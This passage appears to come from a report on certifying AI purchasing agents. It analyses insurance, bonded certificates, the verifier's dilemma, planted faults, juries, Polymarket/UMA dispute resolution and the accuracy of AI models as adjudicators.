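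The policy's limits matter as much as its price. If the policy covers only $100,000 of losses from fraudulent payments, the client would bear $400,000 of a $500,000 fraud loss, even if the overall limit were $50 million. The client should also check whether the exclusions rule out the ways its agent is most likely to fail. A purchasing agent with good order limits will probably fail when a convincing fake supplier fools its model, and an exclusion for model errors could leave that loss uninsured.

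Insurers can look for warning signs in their claims and renewals. If certified developers file claims as often as uncertified ones, the certificate isn't helping insurers predict risk. If careful customers keep leaving while the rest renew, premiums vary too little with risk. Several claims in one week involving agents on the same model suggest a shared fault, but the insurer can spot this only if it recorded each customer's model when it sold the policy.

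## Paying outsiders to check certificates

An insurer has a reason to inspect a developer because the insurer pays for the breaches. A scheme can also let anyone inspect a certified agent and reward whoever proves the certificate false. In the worked example, suppose a check costs a challenger $1,000 and always reveals whether the purchasing agent's safeguards are on. If they are off, the developer loses its $40,000 bond, the challenger receives half of it, and the scheme burns the other half.

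### The verifier's dilemma in numbers

A challenger can't tell which certificates are false without checking them. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and finding a false certificate earns the challenger $20,000. If 10% of certificates are false, a check earns $2,000 on average, twice its cost. If 2% are false, it earns only $400. Checking is profitable only when more than 5% of certificates are false ($1,000 ÷ $20,000).

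Switching off the safeguards saves the developer $20,000 but costs it $40,000 if a challenger checks, so the developer profits on average whenever challengers check fewer than half of all certificates.

Certificates therefore can't all stay true, because challengers would lose money checking them and stop. False certificates would then spread until checking became profitable again. The two sides balance when 5% of certificates are false and challengers check half of all certificates. Economists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium, because each side mixes two actions that pay equally well.

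Of 1,000 certificates, 50 would be false. Challengers would spend $500,000 checking 500 certificates, find 25 false ones and earn $500,000 in rewards. The other 25 false certificates would stay in force and cost clients an extra $1.1 million a year in breaches, on average.

| | False certificates | Certificates checked |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5% | 50% |
| Bond and reward both doubled | 2.5% | 25% |
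| Bond doubled, reward still $20,000 | 5% | 25% |
| Check costs $500 instead of $1,000 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Safeguards cost $30,000 instead of $20,000 | 5% | 75% |

Raising the bond without raising the reward for challengers doesn't reduce the share of false certificates, because that share depends on what challengers stand to gain or lose. It only makes challengers check less often, since the share of checks depends on what the developer stands to gain or lose. Doubling the reward as well halves the share of false certificates, but no finite reward brings it to zero.

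Recruiting more challengers doesn't help either if they share the reward. Suppose many people might check a certificate without seeing who else is checking, and those who find the same fault split the $20,000. Each check is then worth less, so the equilibrium share of false certificates rises from 5% to about 6.9%.

### More general models of the dilemma

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs machine-learning models off the blockchain, posts the results on it and lets bonded validators dispute them. In the paper's equilibrium, the share of false results is C ÷ (R + L), where C is the cost of a check, R is the reward and L is what the checker loses if a false result stands. L is zero for an outsider, which gives the example's 5% ($1,000 ÷ $20,000). A client who would lose an extra $45,000 a year to a careless agent should check once the chance of a false certificate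 passes 1.5% ($1,000 ÷ $65,000). Clients therefore have more reason to check than outsiders do, but when an agent has many clients, each may wait for another to spend the $1,000.

Validators check a share of results equal to (B + C) ÷ (B + S), where B is the gain from a false result that nobody disputes, C is the cost of the computation and S is the stake. This formula follows from the proof, although the theorem prints R in place of the second B. It includes C because a cheating submitter saves the same cost that a checker pays to repeat the computation in full.

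Conway and colleagues also calculate that ten validators make opML 99.9% secure even if each has a 50% chance of being malicious, since one honest validator is enough to overturn a false result. This assumes that every validator who isn't malicious checks results, but in the dilemma most of the danger comes from validators who mean no harm but don't check.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) designs a way to verify that someone trained a model as promised, and also proves a broader result. If checkers can report only "success" or "fail", and honest checking has any cost, no system of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which everyone is certain to be honest. When the work is always honest, a careful checker always reports "success", so a lazy checker can report "success" without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost of the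 check.

They also show that any limited reward stops making checks worthwhile once cheating is rare enough. The share of false certificates must exceed the cost of a check divided by the difference between the reward for catching a cheat and the payment for a clean report. Paying for clean reports therefore raises the threshold. If challengers in the example received $2,000 for each "pass", checking wouldn't be worthwhile until 5.6% of certificates were false, since anyone could collect the $2,000 without looking.

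Optimistic rollups process transactions off a blockchain and post the results on it, and the results stand unless someone challenges them. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the dilemma for these systems and also lets validators challenge blindly, without checking first. In the paper's numerical example, the operator cheats about 30% of the time, which can't be an equilibrium because the validator would earn more by always checking. With the same figures, the operator cheats about 8% of the time in equilibrium, and validators check 96% of the time because a successful attack is worth 24 times the stake. Full honesty is not an equilibrium at these values either, so Landis's main conclusion still holds.

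### When challengers post a bond

For Recourse, Bindschaedler and colleagues work out when a challenge pays if the challenger has to post a bond too. Let b be the bond behind the claim, γ the ratio of the dispute bond to b, c the cost of inspection and p the chance that the claim is false. The winner takes the loser's bond, so the challenger's average profit is

p × b − (1 − p) × γb − c

and it is positive only when p exceeds

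p* = (γ + c/b) ÷ (1 + γ)

If the claim bond is $40,000 and an inspection costs $1,000, p*, the chance of winning at which a challenger breaks even, is about 51% with a $40,000 dispute bond, 11% with a $4,000 bond and 2.5% with no bond.

These figures apply to someone who has to commit money before knowing whether a claim is false. A challenger who checks first, and always learns the truth, disputes only false claims and loses the bond only if the adjudicator gets it wrong. Suppose, in the example, that a winning challenger gets $20,000 and a losing one forfeits $40,000. If the adjudicator recognises a false certificate 90% of the time, checking is profitable once 7% of certificates are false. At 70% accuracy, half of them would have to be false. Below two-thirds, nobody would challenge even an obviously false certificate, because they would lose money on average.

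A small dispute bond solves that problem but encourages frivolous challenges, which delay honest parties and cost money to decide. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report software flaws, usually require no deposit. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended theirs in early 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. Bindschaedler and colleagues let each contract set its own ratio. They advise a lower dispute bond where few people are watching, because losses in their simulations rose sharply when no challenger appeared.

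### The claim that truth is the only rational outcome

Shi and Joo (2025) argue in *Operator* that a well-chosen bond solves the problem. In their proposed protocol, agents post bonds on their work, anyone can challenge the result, and anyone can then challenge the ruling. The bond B must exceed F ÷ P, where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the estimated probability that an error exists. When it does, they write, "truth is the only rational outcome."

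Challenging a claim is worthwhile only if the probability that it is false, multiplied by the bond, exceeds the cost of the challenge. With a $40,000 bond and a $1,000 challenge, challengers must believe that more than 2.5% of claims are false. If the scheme achieved its aim and every claim were true, no bond would be large enough to make challenges worthwhile.

The condition also compares the bond with the wrong amount. Suppose challengers think that 3% of certificates are false, so the condition requires a bond of at least $33,333 and the $40,000 bond passes. Shi and Joo calculate a cheat's expected loss as P (here 3%) times the bond, or $1,200, while the developer saves $20,000 by dropping its safeguards. They use P both for the chance that a claim is wrong and for the chance that challengers catch a wrong claim. The two can be very different, and a developer cares only about the chance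 of being caught.

Shi and Joo partly concede the point later in the paper. They write that challengers may not check obscure tasks because they think errors are so unlikely, and that a deployment can include funding for some challengers to investigate regardless of profit. Their stronger argument is that AI will make checking cheap. In their example, a $10 check would cut false certificates from 5% to 0.05%. But a cheap AI checker still needs access to the agent or its logs, and checkers built on the same model may all miss the same fault.

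### Planting faults for checkers to find

A scheme can keep checking profitable by making sure there are always errors to find. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, an outsourcing protocol built on this idea. Teutsch and Reitwießner reasoned that people paid just to check have no reason to check properly, and that people paid only for finding errors won't check if they think there are none. Truebit therefore pays checkers for finding errors and forces the people who do the computations, called solvers, to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks.

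The economist David Rahman studied the same problem in ordinary workplaces in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his solution, the employer secretly tells the worker to slack off now and then and rewards the monitor for reporting it.

In the purchasing example, suppose that the certifier has planted 5% of the certificates open to challenge, and that these are false and carry the usual $20,000 reward. Even if every real developer is honest, a check then earns $1,000 on average, which just covers its cost. With slightly more planted certificates, checking is profitable however honest the developers are, so challengers check every certificate and a careless developer can expect to lose its bond. The certifier could plant a fault by switching off the supplier check in a copy of an agent, as long as no client uses that copy.

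The rewards cost the scheme about $1,000 per certificate, which fees have to cover because honest developers forfeit no bonds. This is affordable because the safeguards leave the two firms $25,000 a year better off.

A challenger who checks nothing could dispute every certificate to collect the rewards. If 5% of certificates contain planted faults, this strategy loses money on average whenever the dispute bond is above about $1,053. Planted faults therefore allow a much smaller dispute bond than the $40,000 that would match the developer's.

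Rarer faults need larger prizes. At Truebit's rate of one in a thousand, a challenger whose checks cost $1,000 each needs a $1 million prize to break even on average, and would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing after spending $1 million on a thousand checks. At a 5% rate, 20 checks cost $20,000 and leave about the same chance of finding nothing. Planting faults more often therefore lets individuals and small firms take part, not just companies that can afford many unsuccessful checks.

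Nobody should be able to predict where the planted errors are. In Truebit, a solver first publishes a digital fingerprint of a secret random number, then fingerprints of one correct and one incorrect answer. The secret number and the next block on the blockchain determine which answer the solver must present. Challengers learn only after the challenge deadline whether an error was forced. The client still gets the correct answer, because the solver has to reveal it after a challenge.

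Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the whole arrangement would need a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, because checkers duplicate one another's work and people may demand more for an occasional jackpot than for a steady wage. At those rates, a $1,000 check would add $5,000 to $50,000 to the price of a certificate, and $50,000 is twice what the safeguards are worth. The $1,000 in the example is therefore a minimum.

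Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Landis notes that if only certain operators make deliberate mistakes, validators will check only those operators. If every planted fault is a switched-off supplier check, challengers will test only for that and ignore the order limits and the list of known fraudsters. The faults need to vary in kind and difficulty, and some should appear in agents from established developers.

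### Proof that a checker looked

A scheme can also hide something harmless that only a real check would reveal. In the proof-of-learning design by Zhao and colleagues, the trainer secretly picks some stages of the training and runs them honestly, but with one of two alternative sources of randomness. These marked stages are still valid, but a checker who repeats one the usual way gets a different result and must work out which alternative the trainer used. The scheme pays for each marker correctly identified and charges a larger penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing is unprofitable. If a fifth of the stages carry markers, as in their experiments, the payment per marker has to exceed 11 times the cost of checking a stage.

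This avoids the impossibility theorem because a checker now reports more than "success" or "fail". A certifier could do something similar with the purchasing agent, for example by having the supplier check return a code whenever it blocks a test invoice and paying for each correct code. Each checker would need a different code, since otherwise the first checker to get it could sell it to the rest.

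opML's version punishes people for not looking. The submitter at first publishes only a fingerprint of the result. Each validator has to respond if a fingerprint made from their own address and the result falls below a set number, so validators can't tell whether they must respond without doing the computation. Anyone who should have responded and didn't pays a penalty. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, times the penalty, exceeds the cost of the check. Conway and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $0.002 for a language-model request that costs $0.001 to compute.

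The method works only if every honest checker gets exactly the same result. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, point out that machine learning often gives slightly different outputs on different machines, so a system that compares fingerprints can reject an honest result as wrong. opML avoids this by replacing ordinary arithmetic with versions that give the same answer everywhere, but this loses some accuracy. An inspection of a purchasing agent can't be reproduced this exactly, because two careful inspectors may send different fake invoices and see different replies.

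### Comparing checkers with one another

When no trusted party knows the right answers, a scheme can pay each checker according to how well their report matches someone else's. But two lazy checkers who both write "pass" agree perfectly, so *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) combines comparison with markers that only a real check would reveal.

Suppose that 20% of agents carry a harmless marker, half of them type A and half type B, and that two people inspect each agent separately. The scheme could pay each of them as follows:

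| Checker's report | Partner's report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A marker | The same marker | $6,000 |
| A marker | Anything else | −$1,000 |
| No marker | No marker | $0 |
| No marker | A marker | −$500 |

If the partner is honest, a careful checker earns $1,200 on average and spends $1,000. Someone who always reports "no marker" without looking loses $100 on average, and someone who always reports type A loses $300. Zhao and colleagues prove that payment rules like this exist for two checkers under fairly mild conditions, as long as real cheating is rare. They extend the result to larger groups by averaging the scores from each pair.

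These guarantees assume that most of the other checkers are honest. Two people who agree to report type A every time would each collect $6,000 without inspecting anything. Zhao and colleagues analyse small groups of colluding or malicious checkers but not one person posing as several, which they expect the blockchain to prevent. A certifier that placed the markers itself doesn't need to compare checkers' reports with each other, since it can check each one against its own records.

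When outsiders are paid partly for agreeing with one another, they can earn money by copying instead of checking. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to run AI models, is divided into markets called subnets, which pay validators to score the models. A validator's pay depends partly on how close its scores are to the median, weighted by how many tokens each validator has staked. A validator can match the median by copying the others' published scores without testing any models. If the models change slowly, even old scores may be close enough. Subnets can hide new scores for a while, which prevents direct copying but not the reuse of old scores.

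*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. A validator's reward had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with its stake, but only about 0.5 with its agreement with the median, which measures conformity and not accuracy. For the people running the models, the correlation between the scores they received and their rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30.

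Rewards depend on stake partly by design, so these figures don't prove that the scores are bad. Lui and Sun warn about copying but don't measure how common it is. They also found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. A small group of holders can therefore set the median that everyone else gets paid to match, even if they test nothing.

### Paying checkers a retainer

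The scheme can also hire checkers and pay them whether or not they find a fault. In the example, inspecting a random sample of slightly more than half of all certificates each year deters developers at an average cost of about $500 per certificate. That is half the cost of the planted rewards, and the cost doesn't depend on how many certificates are false.

Landis considers a similar rule for rollups, with random checks by a program on the blockchain, and finds that it saves little because the program has to check nearly everything when an attack is worth far more than the stake. Checking half is enough for the purchasing agent only because its developer would gain much less from dropping its safeguards than it would lose.

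A checker on a retainer can write "pass" without checking anything and keep the money. To deter this, the scheme can hold a deposit from each checker and take it if they miss a planted fault. If skipping a check saves $1,000 and the deposit is $10,000, more than 10% of assignments have to contain a planted fault. A $50,000 deposit lowers that threshold to 2%. These faults need no prizes, so they cost much less than the ones planted to attract volunteers. But the scheme depends on a few people whom a developer can identify and approach.

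### Who could challenge the rollups

Optimistic rollups are the largest live test of paid challenges. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report that rollups secure more than $40 billion in assets. Landis describes the usual rule, in which users wait about seven days to withdraw money so that validators have time to find errors. A successful challenger gets half of the operator's stake, and the protocol burns the rest.

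Successful challenges on the big rollups have been extremely rare, but for years few people could have made one. Arbitrum, the largest, let only approved parties validate results until early 2025. Optimism, the second largest when Landis wrote, gave outsiders no working way to dispute a result until June 2024. The lack of challenges before those dates is not evidence either way about whether the results were correct.

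Optimism's new fault proof system stayed open to anyone for about two months. In August 2024, after outside reviews they had commissioned found serious flaws, the developers restricted it to approved parties again. They reopened it in September with the flaws fixed, and no one was reported to have exploited them. The flaws were in the part of the system that settles disputes, so a challenger might have been right and still lost. Challenges probably would not have exposed the flaws, because nobody had yet posted a false result.

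Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not become a practical problem because the rollups' operators were still centralised. A known company that posts a false result risks its whole business, which deters it much more than the risk of losing its stake. Heavy users also run their own copies of the software to get data and protect their money, so they do some checking without any reward. A certified purchasing agent with a few dozen clients may have no users who do this.

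### Audit contests and bug bounties

Software security has the longest experience of paying outsiders to find faults. Bug bounties stay open indefinitely and pay only for valid reports, so they are fully subject to the verifier's dilemma. Hunters look where they expect to find faults, and well-tested or obscure code gets little attention. An audit contest, like those Code4rena and Sherlock run for smart contracts, sets aside a pool of prize money for a few weeks and divides it among the people who find faults. The large pool and new code attract many reviewers at once.

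Contests usually pay each person less for a fault that many people report, which encourages them to look for less obvious ones. But each contest covers one version of the code and ends on a fixed date. A contest on the purchasing agent would test it with the model it ran on that month, and nobody would have a reason to look again after an update. A bounty could cover the months between contests.

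Code reviews and a bounty both failed to protect the lending service Euler, which lost nearly $200 million in the 2023 attack. Several firms had reviewed its code, and the bounty was worth up to $1 million. The flaw had reportedly been public for about eight months before the attack, but nobody claimed the bounty in that time. Either no honest reviewer looked closely enough, or the bounty was too small to interest the person who eventually found the flaw.

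A challenger who finds a fault may earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it. One who discovers that the purchasing agent accepts fake suppliers could collect $20,000 for reporting the fault or invoice the client for $500,000 as a fake supplier. Most people would never consider the fraud, and the law deters many of the others, but it may not deter an anonymous challenger in another country. To reduce the risk, the scheme could raise the reward for the most dangerous faults or shorten the time between a report and a fix.

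Outsiders also need permission to run tests. Anyone who tests the supplier check by sending a fake invoice does the same thing as a fraudster, at least until the payment goes through. The certificate should specify which tests are allowed and who has to return any money paid out. Otherwise, cautious researchers will stay away, and only fraudsters will send fake invoices.

### What a low dispute rate means

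The dilemma makes it hard to tell, when challenges are rare, whether developers are honest or no one is checking. In the example, challengers expose 2.5% of certificates as false. After the bond and reward double, they expose about 0.6%, partly because fewer developers cheat and partly because fewer people check. If everyone stopped checking, no false certificates would be exposed, and soon nearly every certificate would be false. The same uncertainty applies to prediction markets such as Polymarket, where most outcomes go undisputed.

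If challengers expose few false certificates, the scheme's operators can plant faults to judge whether few exist or challengers are missing most of them, because the operators know how many faults they planted. Suppose that in a year challengers expose three false certificates out of 1,000, not counting planted ones. If they also found 90% of the planted faults, there were probably three or four false certificates in total, but if they found only 10%, there were probably about 30. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Faults that a developer deliberately hides will usually be harder to find, so the true number may be higher.

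A few planted faults are enough to give a useful estimate of the share of faults challengers would catch. If challengers find all 20 of 20 planted faults, the scheme's operators can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar ones. If they find none, they would probably catch fewer than 14%.

The scheme should also record who found the faults and how quickly. If one firm found 19 of the 20 faults, nearly all the checking would stop if that firm lost interest. If challengers find most faults a day after the challenge window closes, the window is too short. If they find planted faults in the order limits but never in the list of known fraudsters, a clean record is no evidence that the list is sound.

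## Deciding disputed claims

A challenger who finds a fault still has to convince an adjudicator. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fake invoice that a challenger sent as a permitted test. The developer replies that the invoice named a subsidiary of an approved supplier, so the supplier check worked. The adjudicator must then decide whether the developer loses its $40,000 bond.

### Six kinds of adjudicator

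| Adjudicator | Claims it can settle | Cost and delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the computation | Whether a program gives a stated output for a stated input | Computing costs; minutes, plus time for both sides to respond | Different machines give different answers, or the input was false |
| Attested hardware | Which software ran, and when | Low; seconds | The machine's owner forges the record, or the input was false |
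| Expert panel | Whether safeguards met a professional standard | High; often weeks | Leans towards whoever appoints it |
| Random jury | Ordinary questions of fact and wording | Fees for a few jurors; days, longer after an appeal | Misses technical points |
| Vote by token holders | Facts that anyone can look up | Two to four days on UMA | Follows the largest holders |
| AI judge | Claims with good written evidence | From under a cent; minutes | Repeats the same mistake every time |

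In some systems, the two sides of a dispute over a computation compare their records until they find the first step on which they disagree. A smart contract then repeats only that step, so it does little work even when the computation is large. For a billion steps, the two sides need about 30 comparisons, because each one halves the number of steps in doubt. A program could check the agent's payments against the approved list this way, but it would repeat any mistake in the list itself.

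Attested hardware is a processor that signs a statement identifying the program it ran. That statement could show that the supplier check was on when the agent paid the invoice, which is otherwise hard to establish afterwards. But the developer often controls the machine, and anyone who extracted its signing key could sign a false statement.

Neither method can determine whether the supplier check was good enough, because that calls for judgment. The scheme could appoint experts to decide, such as three fraud investigators. Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, uses its own staff. An operations team checks outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Decisions are quick and everyone knows who made them, but traders have to trust one company.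 In a certificate scheme, the developer should not choose the experts, for the same reason that Gujarat's factories should not have chosen their auditors.

A scheme can use several adjudicators in turn, starting with the cheapest. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, describes a process in which an approved party proposes an answer, anyone can dispute it, token holders vote on disputes, and an administrator can overrule a defective vote. The last resort is the courts, which may not undo a wrong result but can award compensation.

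### Juries and the cats of Kleros

Kleros is a blockchain arbitration service that draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. A larger stake gives a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those who vote against it can lose part of their stake. The party that loses the dispute can pay for an appeal to a larger jury.

Appeals to larger juries correct careless mistakes well, but they can make verdicts worse when most jurors misunderstand the question. If each juror is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a jury of three reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases and a jury of seven in 97%. But if only 40% of jurors know that a subsidiary is a separate company and so needs its own entry on the approved list, a jury of three decides the purchasing dispute correctly 35% of the time and a jury of seven only 29%.

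In 2018, Kleros tested its juries in a pilot called Doges on Trial. People submitted pictures to a list of images of Doge, a meme about a Shiba Inu dog, and anyone could challenge an entry before a jury. Kleros offered payment to anyone who got a cat onto the list. This used the planted fault from the previous section to test both the challengers and the jury. If a cat got onto the list, either nobody challenged it or the jury got it wrong, and the records show which.

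A certifier could run the same test by paying people to get certificates for agents without safeguards. It would have to refund their bonds. If the scheme catches 90% of false certificates and each bond is $40,000, then without refunds an attempt would lose money on average for any prize below $360,000. The adjudicator must not know which cases are tests, or it will take more care over those. The test cases also need to be hard, because a jury that can tell a cat from a dog may still misjudge a subsidiary's invoice.

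### From proposal to vote on Polymarket

The best-documented system of bonded claims and open challenges belongs to Polymarket, where people buy shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Polymarket has mostly relied on UMA, a separate protocol, to report what happened. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records:

1. When Polymarket sets up a question, its contract stores the rules and asks UMA for an answer. The request can stay open for days or months because the event has not happened yet.
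2. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. The final answers are yes, no and a 50–50 split. A proposer can also report that it is too early to say, which leaves the question open.
3. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond and dispute the proposal during the challenge window. Kota puts the window at two hours to two days. If nobody disputes the proposal, it stands.
4. A first dispute cancels the round, and the contract opens a new request for the same question.
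5. A second dispute usually sends the question to UMA's token holders, who submit hidden votes and then reveal them. Larger stakes carry more votes, and holders who vote against the final result lose some tokens.
6. Polymarket's contract reads the result and pays the winning shares.

The extra round in step 4 saves voters' time, because someone who disputes a correct proposal out of malice or confusion forces only a second proposal, which typically arrives within an hour. Only questions that are disputed again go to a vote. The median time from that later dispute to settlement was about three to four days, depending on the version of Polymarket's contract.

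Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes by 30 November 2025, a dispute rate of 1%. In 253 of the disputes, the request had replaced an earlier one. About 200 disputes, or roughly one for every 800 proposals, reached the stage that includes a vote.

Other dispute figures differ because they measure different things. Kota reports that about 1.5% of proposals across UMA are disputed. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputes in Polymarket's own data on 140,582 events, or about 0.4%.

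These rates don't measure how often the system reaches a wrong answer. In November 2025, first proposals on the newest version of the contract matched the settled result 99.9% of the time, but a proposal that nobody disputes becomes the settled result, so it matches by definition. To judge accuracy, Nechepurenko would have needed to know when each answer became clear in the outside world, which the blockchain doesn't record.

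Rules can also change while a question is open. Nechepurenko found 1,570 updates, all but 21 of which verifiably came from the question's creator. Of the creators' clarifications he matched to requests, 83% came after the request had opened and before anyone had proposed an answer. Another 6% came after a dispute had reset the question and before the next proposal. Most were therefore not attempts to rescue a disputed proposal, but traders may have bought shares under the old wording. Rahman and colleagues warn that such clarifications can change what people have already bet on, and that some traders miss them.

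A certifier also has an incentive to change the wording after a challenge. If a challenger proves that the agent paid a subsidiary of an approved supplier, the certifier could add a note that such subsidiaries count as approved. The contract should therefore require the adjudicator to apply the wording in force on the day of the payment.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, traders had about $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the Trump administration before April. The market settled as "yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal. A bond of $750 backed the proposal to settle it that way.

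A trader who held 100,000 "yes" shares would have received $100,000 from that result, so a false proposal with a $750 bond would be profitable for them on average even if it had only a 1% chance of standing. A fixed bond therefore deters very little in a large market, where the result depends on the people who dispute and vote.

Some observers saw manipulation. The article *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* accuses the owner of a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which had become one of the largest stakers of UMA tokens, of attacking the vote. Others reportedly blamed careless voting. In their account, the large voters were the same ones who ruled on most disputes, had no bets on Polymarket, and ignored a late clarification because they expected everyone else to vote "yes".

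The careless reading is plausible because UMA's voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the final result, whether or not that result is true. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Rahman and colleagues say the system usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to expect from each other. They cite the mineral market, where people may have feared voting for the truth after large holders had backed the other side. Hidden ballots don't fully prevent this, since a large holder can announce a vote in advance.

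The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Knowing whether the large voters also held "yes" shares, perhaps through other wallets, would help. Under either account, a few holders could produce a result that most outsiders thought false.

### Zelensky's suit

The next big dispute was more about wording. Traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. During that period he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. According to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, the BBC and the New York Post were among those who called the outfit a suit. UMA's voters settled on "no" in July.

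Later descriptions of the clothes still disagree. Wen and colleagues report that some people rejected the label because the outfit lacked a matching set or a tie, while Rahman and colleagues describe the trousers as matching the jacket. They classify the dispute as a borderline case, like the question of whether finding debris from the Titan submersible counted as finding the submersible.

Traders who lost money accused large token holders of deciding the result to suit themselves. A prominent bettor known as RememberAmalek complained instead that UMA's penalties push people to "vote with the perceived majority". Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Voters could honestly have answered either way, so the result alone is weak evidence of manipulation. The same ambiguity would also make it hard to detect a voter who chose "no" to win a bet.

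Polymarket's question writers seem to have learned from this kind of dispute. For a later market on whether Trump and Putin would hug, they wrote a paragraph defining a hug. A certifier who uses the phrase "working spending safeguards" should define it just as carefully.

### Who holds the votes

Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. Any group with more than 35% can block a result, so the top five could do so together. Even fewer people could be involved, because one person can own several wallets.

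In 2026, Bloomberg reported that nine anonymous wallets effectively controlled Polymarket's most disputed markets. CryptoRank adds that they held half the combined voting power of the more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, and that they were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they joined. Their owners may win because they have enough votes to decide the outcome, because they judge the facts well, or because smaller holders copy them to avoid penalties, and their record would look much the same in each case.

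Conflicts of interest are easier to measure. The Defiant and Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* both summarise a Wall Street Journal investigation of blockchain records from May 2026. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five. A Polymarket account doesn't prove bias in a particular vote, and people who bet on politics may know more about it, but a court would not let a juror bet on the verdict.

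Barring people who hold shares in the disputed market from voting would stop only those who trade and vote from the same wallet. Rahman and colleagues favour secret ballots, panels drawn at random from the token holders, and larger panels on appeal. A later section covers the separate danger of someone buying or bribing a majority.

### Fewer proposers and a choice of oracles

UMA has tried to reduce bad proposals by limiting who can make them. Since August 2025, Polymarket's newer markets have used a version of UMA's system that can restrict proposals to an approved list of proposers. Nechepurenko could not tell from the records which requests enforced the list. Polymarket's help page still said that anyone could propose an answer.

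In September 2025, one address made 66% of the proposals on this version and the top five made 85%. By November, the leading address's share had fallen to 45%, and 89 addresses had made at least one proposal. Disputes were much less concentrated. In November, 39 addresses filed 64 of them.

People disputed 0.26% of proposals on this version, compared with 2.6% on one of its predecessors. Experienced proposers probably make fewer premature or careless claims, but the questions in the newer markets may also have been easier. Disputers may also watch trusted proposers less closely, which would be another case of the verifier's dilemma. Restricting proposals to an approved list doesn't change the voting on disputed claims.

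Disputes still increased as Polymarket grew. Bloomberg counted 230 contracts that went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 contracts had more than $1 billion of trading. In June, traders disputed an $85 million market about a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy and a $345 million market on peace with Iran. Dina (2026) explains in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the Iran dispute was about whether an interim agreement could meet a requirement for "permanent" peace.

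In October 2026, Polymarket began testing a rebuilt system that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as a tentative date for new markets to switch to it. According to CoinGape's *Polymarket Unveils Protocol V2*, UMA will keep handling bonded claims, while Chainlink will give quicker answers where a price feed exists. Because this takes the mechanical questions away from UMA's voters, the remaining questions will be harder on average, and UMA's dispute rate could rise even if its voters do no worse.

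### AI judges

AI models could replace voters, since they are quick, cheap and have no bets of their own, but their reported accuracy may not carry over to disputed claims. Kota cites a UMA bot that is right about 90% of the time and costs half a cent per answer. Rahman and colleagues cite a Chainlink test on 1,660 Polymarket questions in which AI was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. Most of these questions were presumably ones that nobody would dispute, while an adjudicator mainly sees hard ones.

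Wen and colleagues asked five models with web search to decide 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and then resolved. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
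| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

With 259 markets, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the top three models are too close to rank. The scores also measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so a model that matched a mistaken vote would be marked correct. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that ignored this instruction and found news of the result would score too high.

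Asking the same model again is a poor form of appeal, as Qwen Max's answers show. The model disagreed with UMA on 28 markets, but its answers varied on only ten markets, so it gave the same answer all three times in at least 18 of the disagreements. If UMA was right in those cases, the model was wrong all three times.

Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which markets people would dispute. On a sample with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes mostly arise from later events, such as conflicting reports. A certifier therefore can't count on a model to find ambiguities in a draft certificate just by reading it. The invented cases suggested earlier are a better test because they include the kinds of events that lead to disputes.

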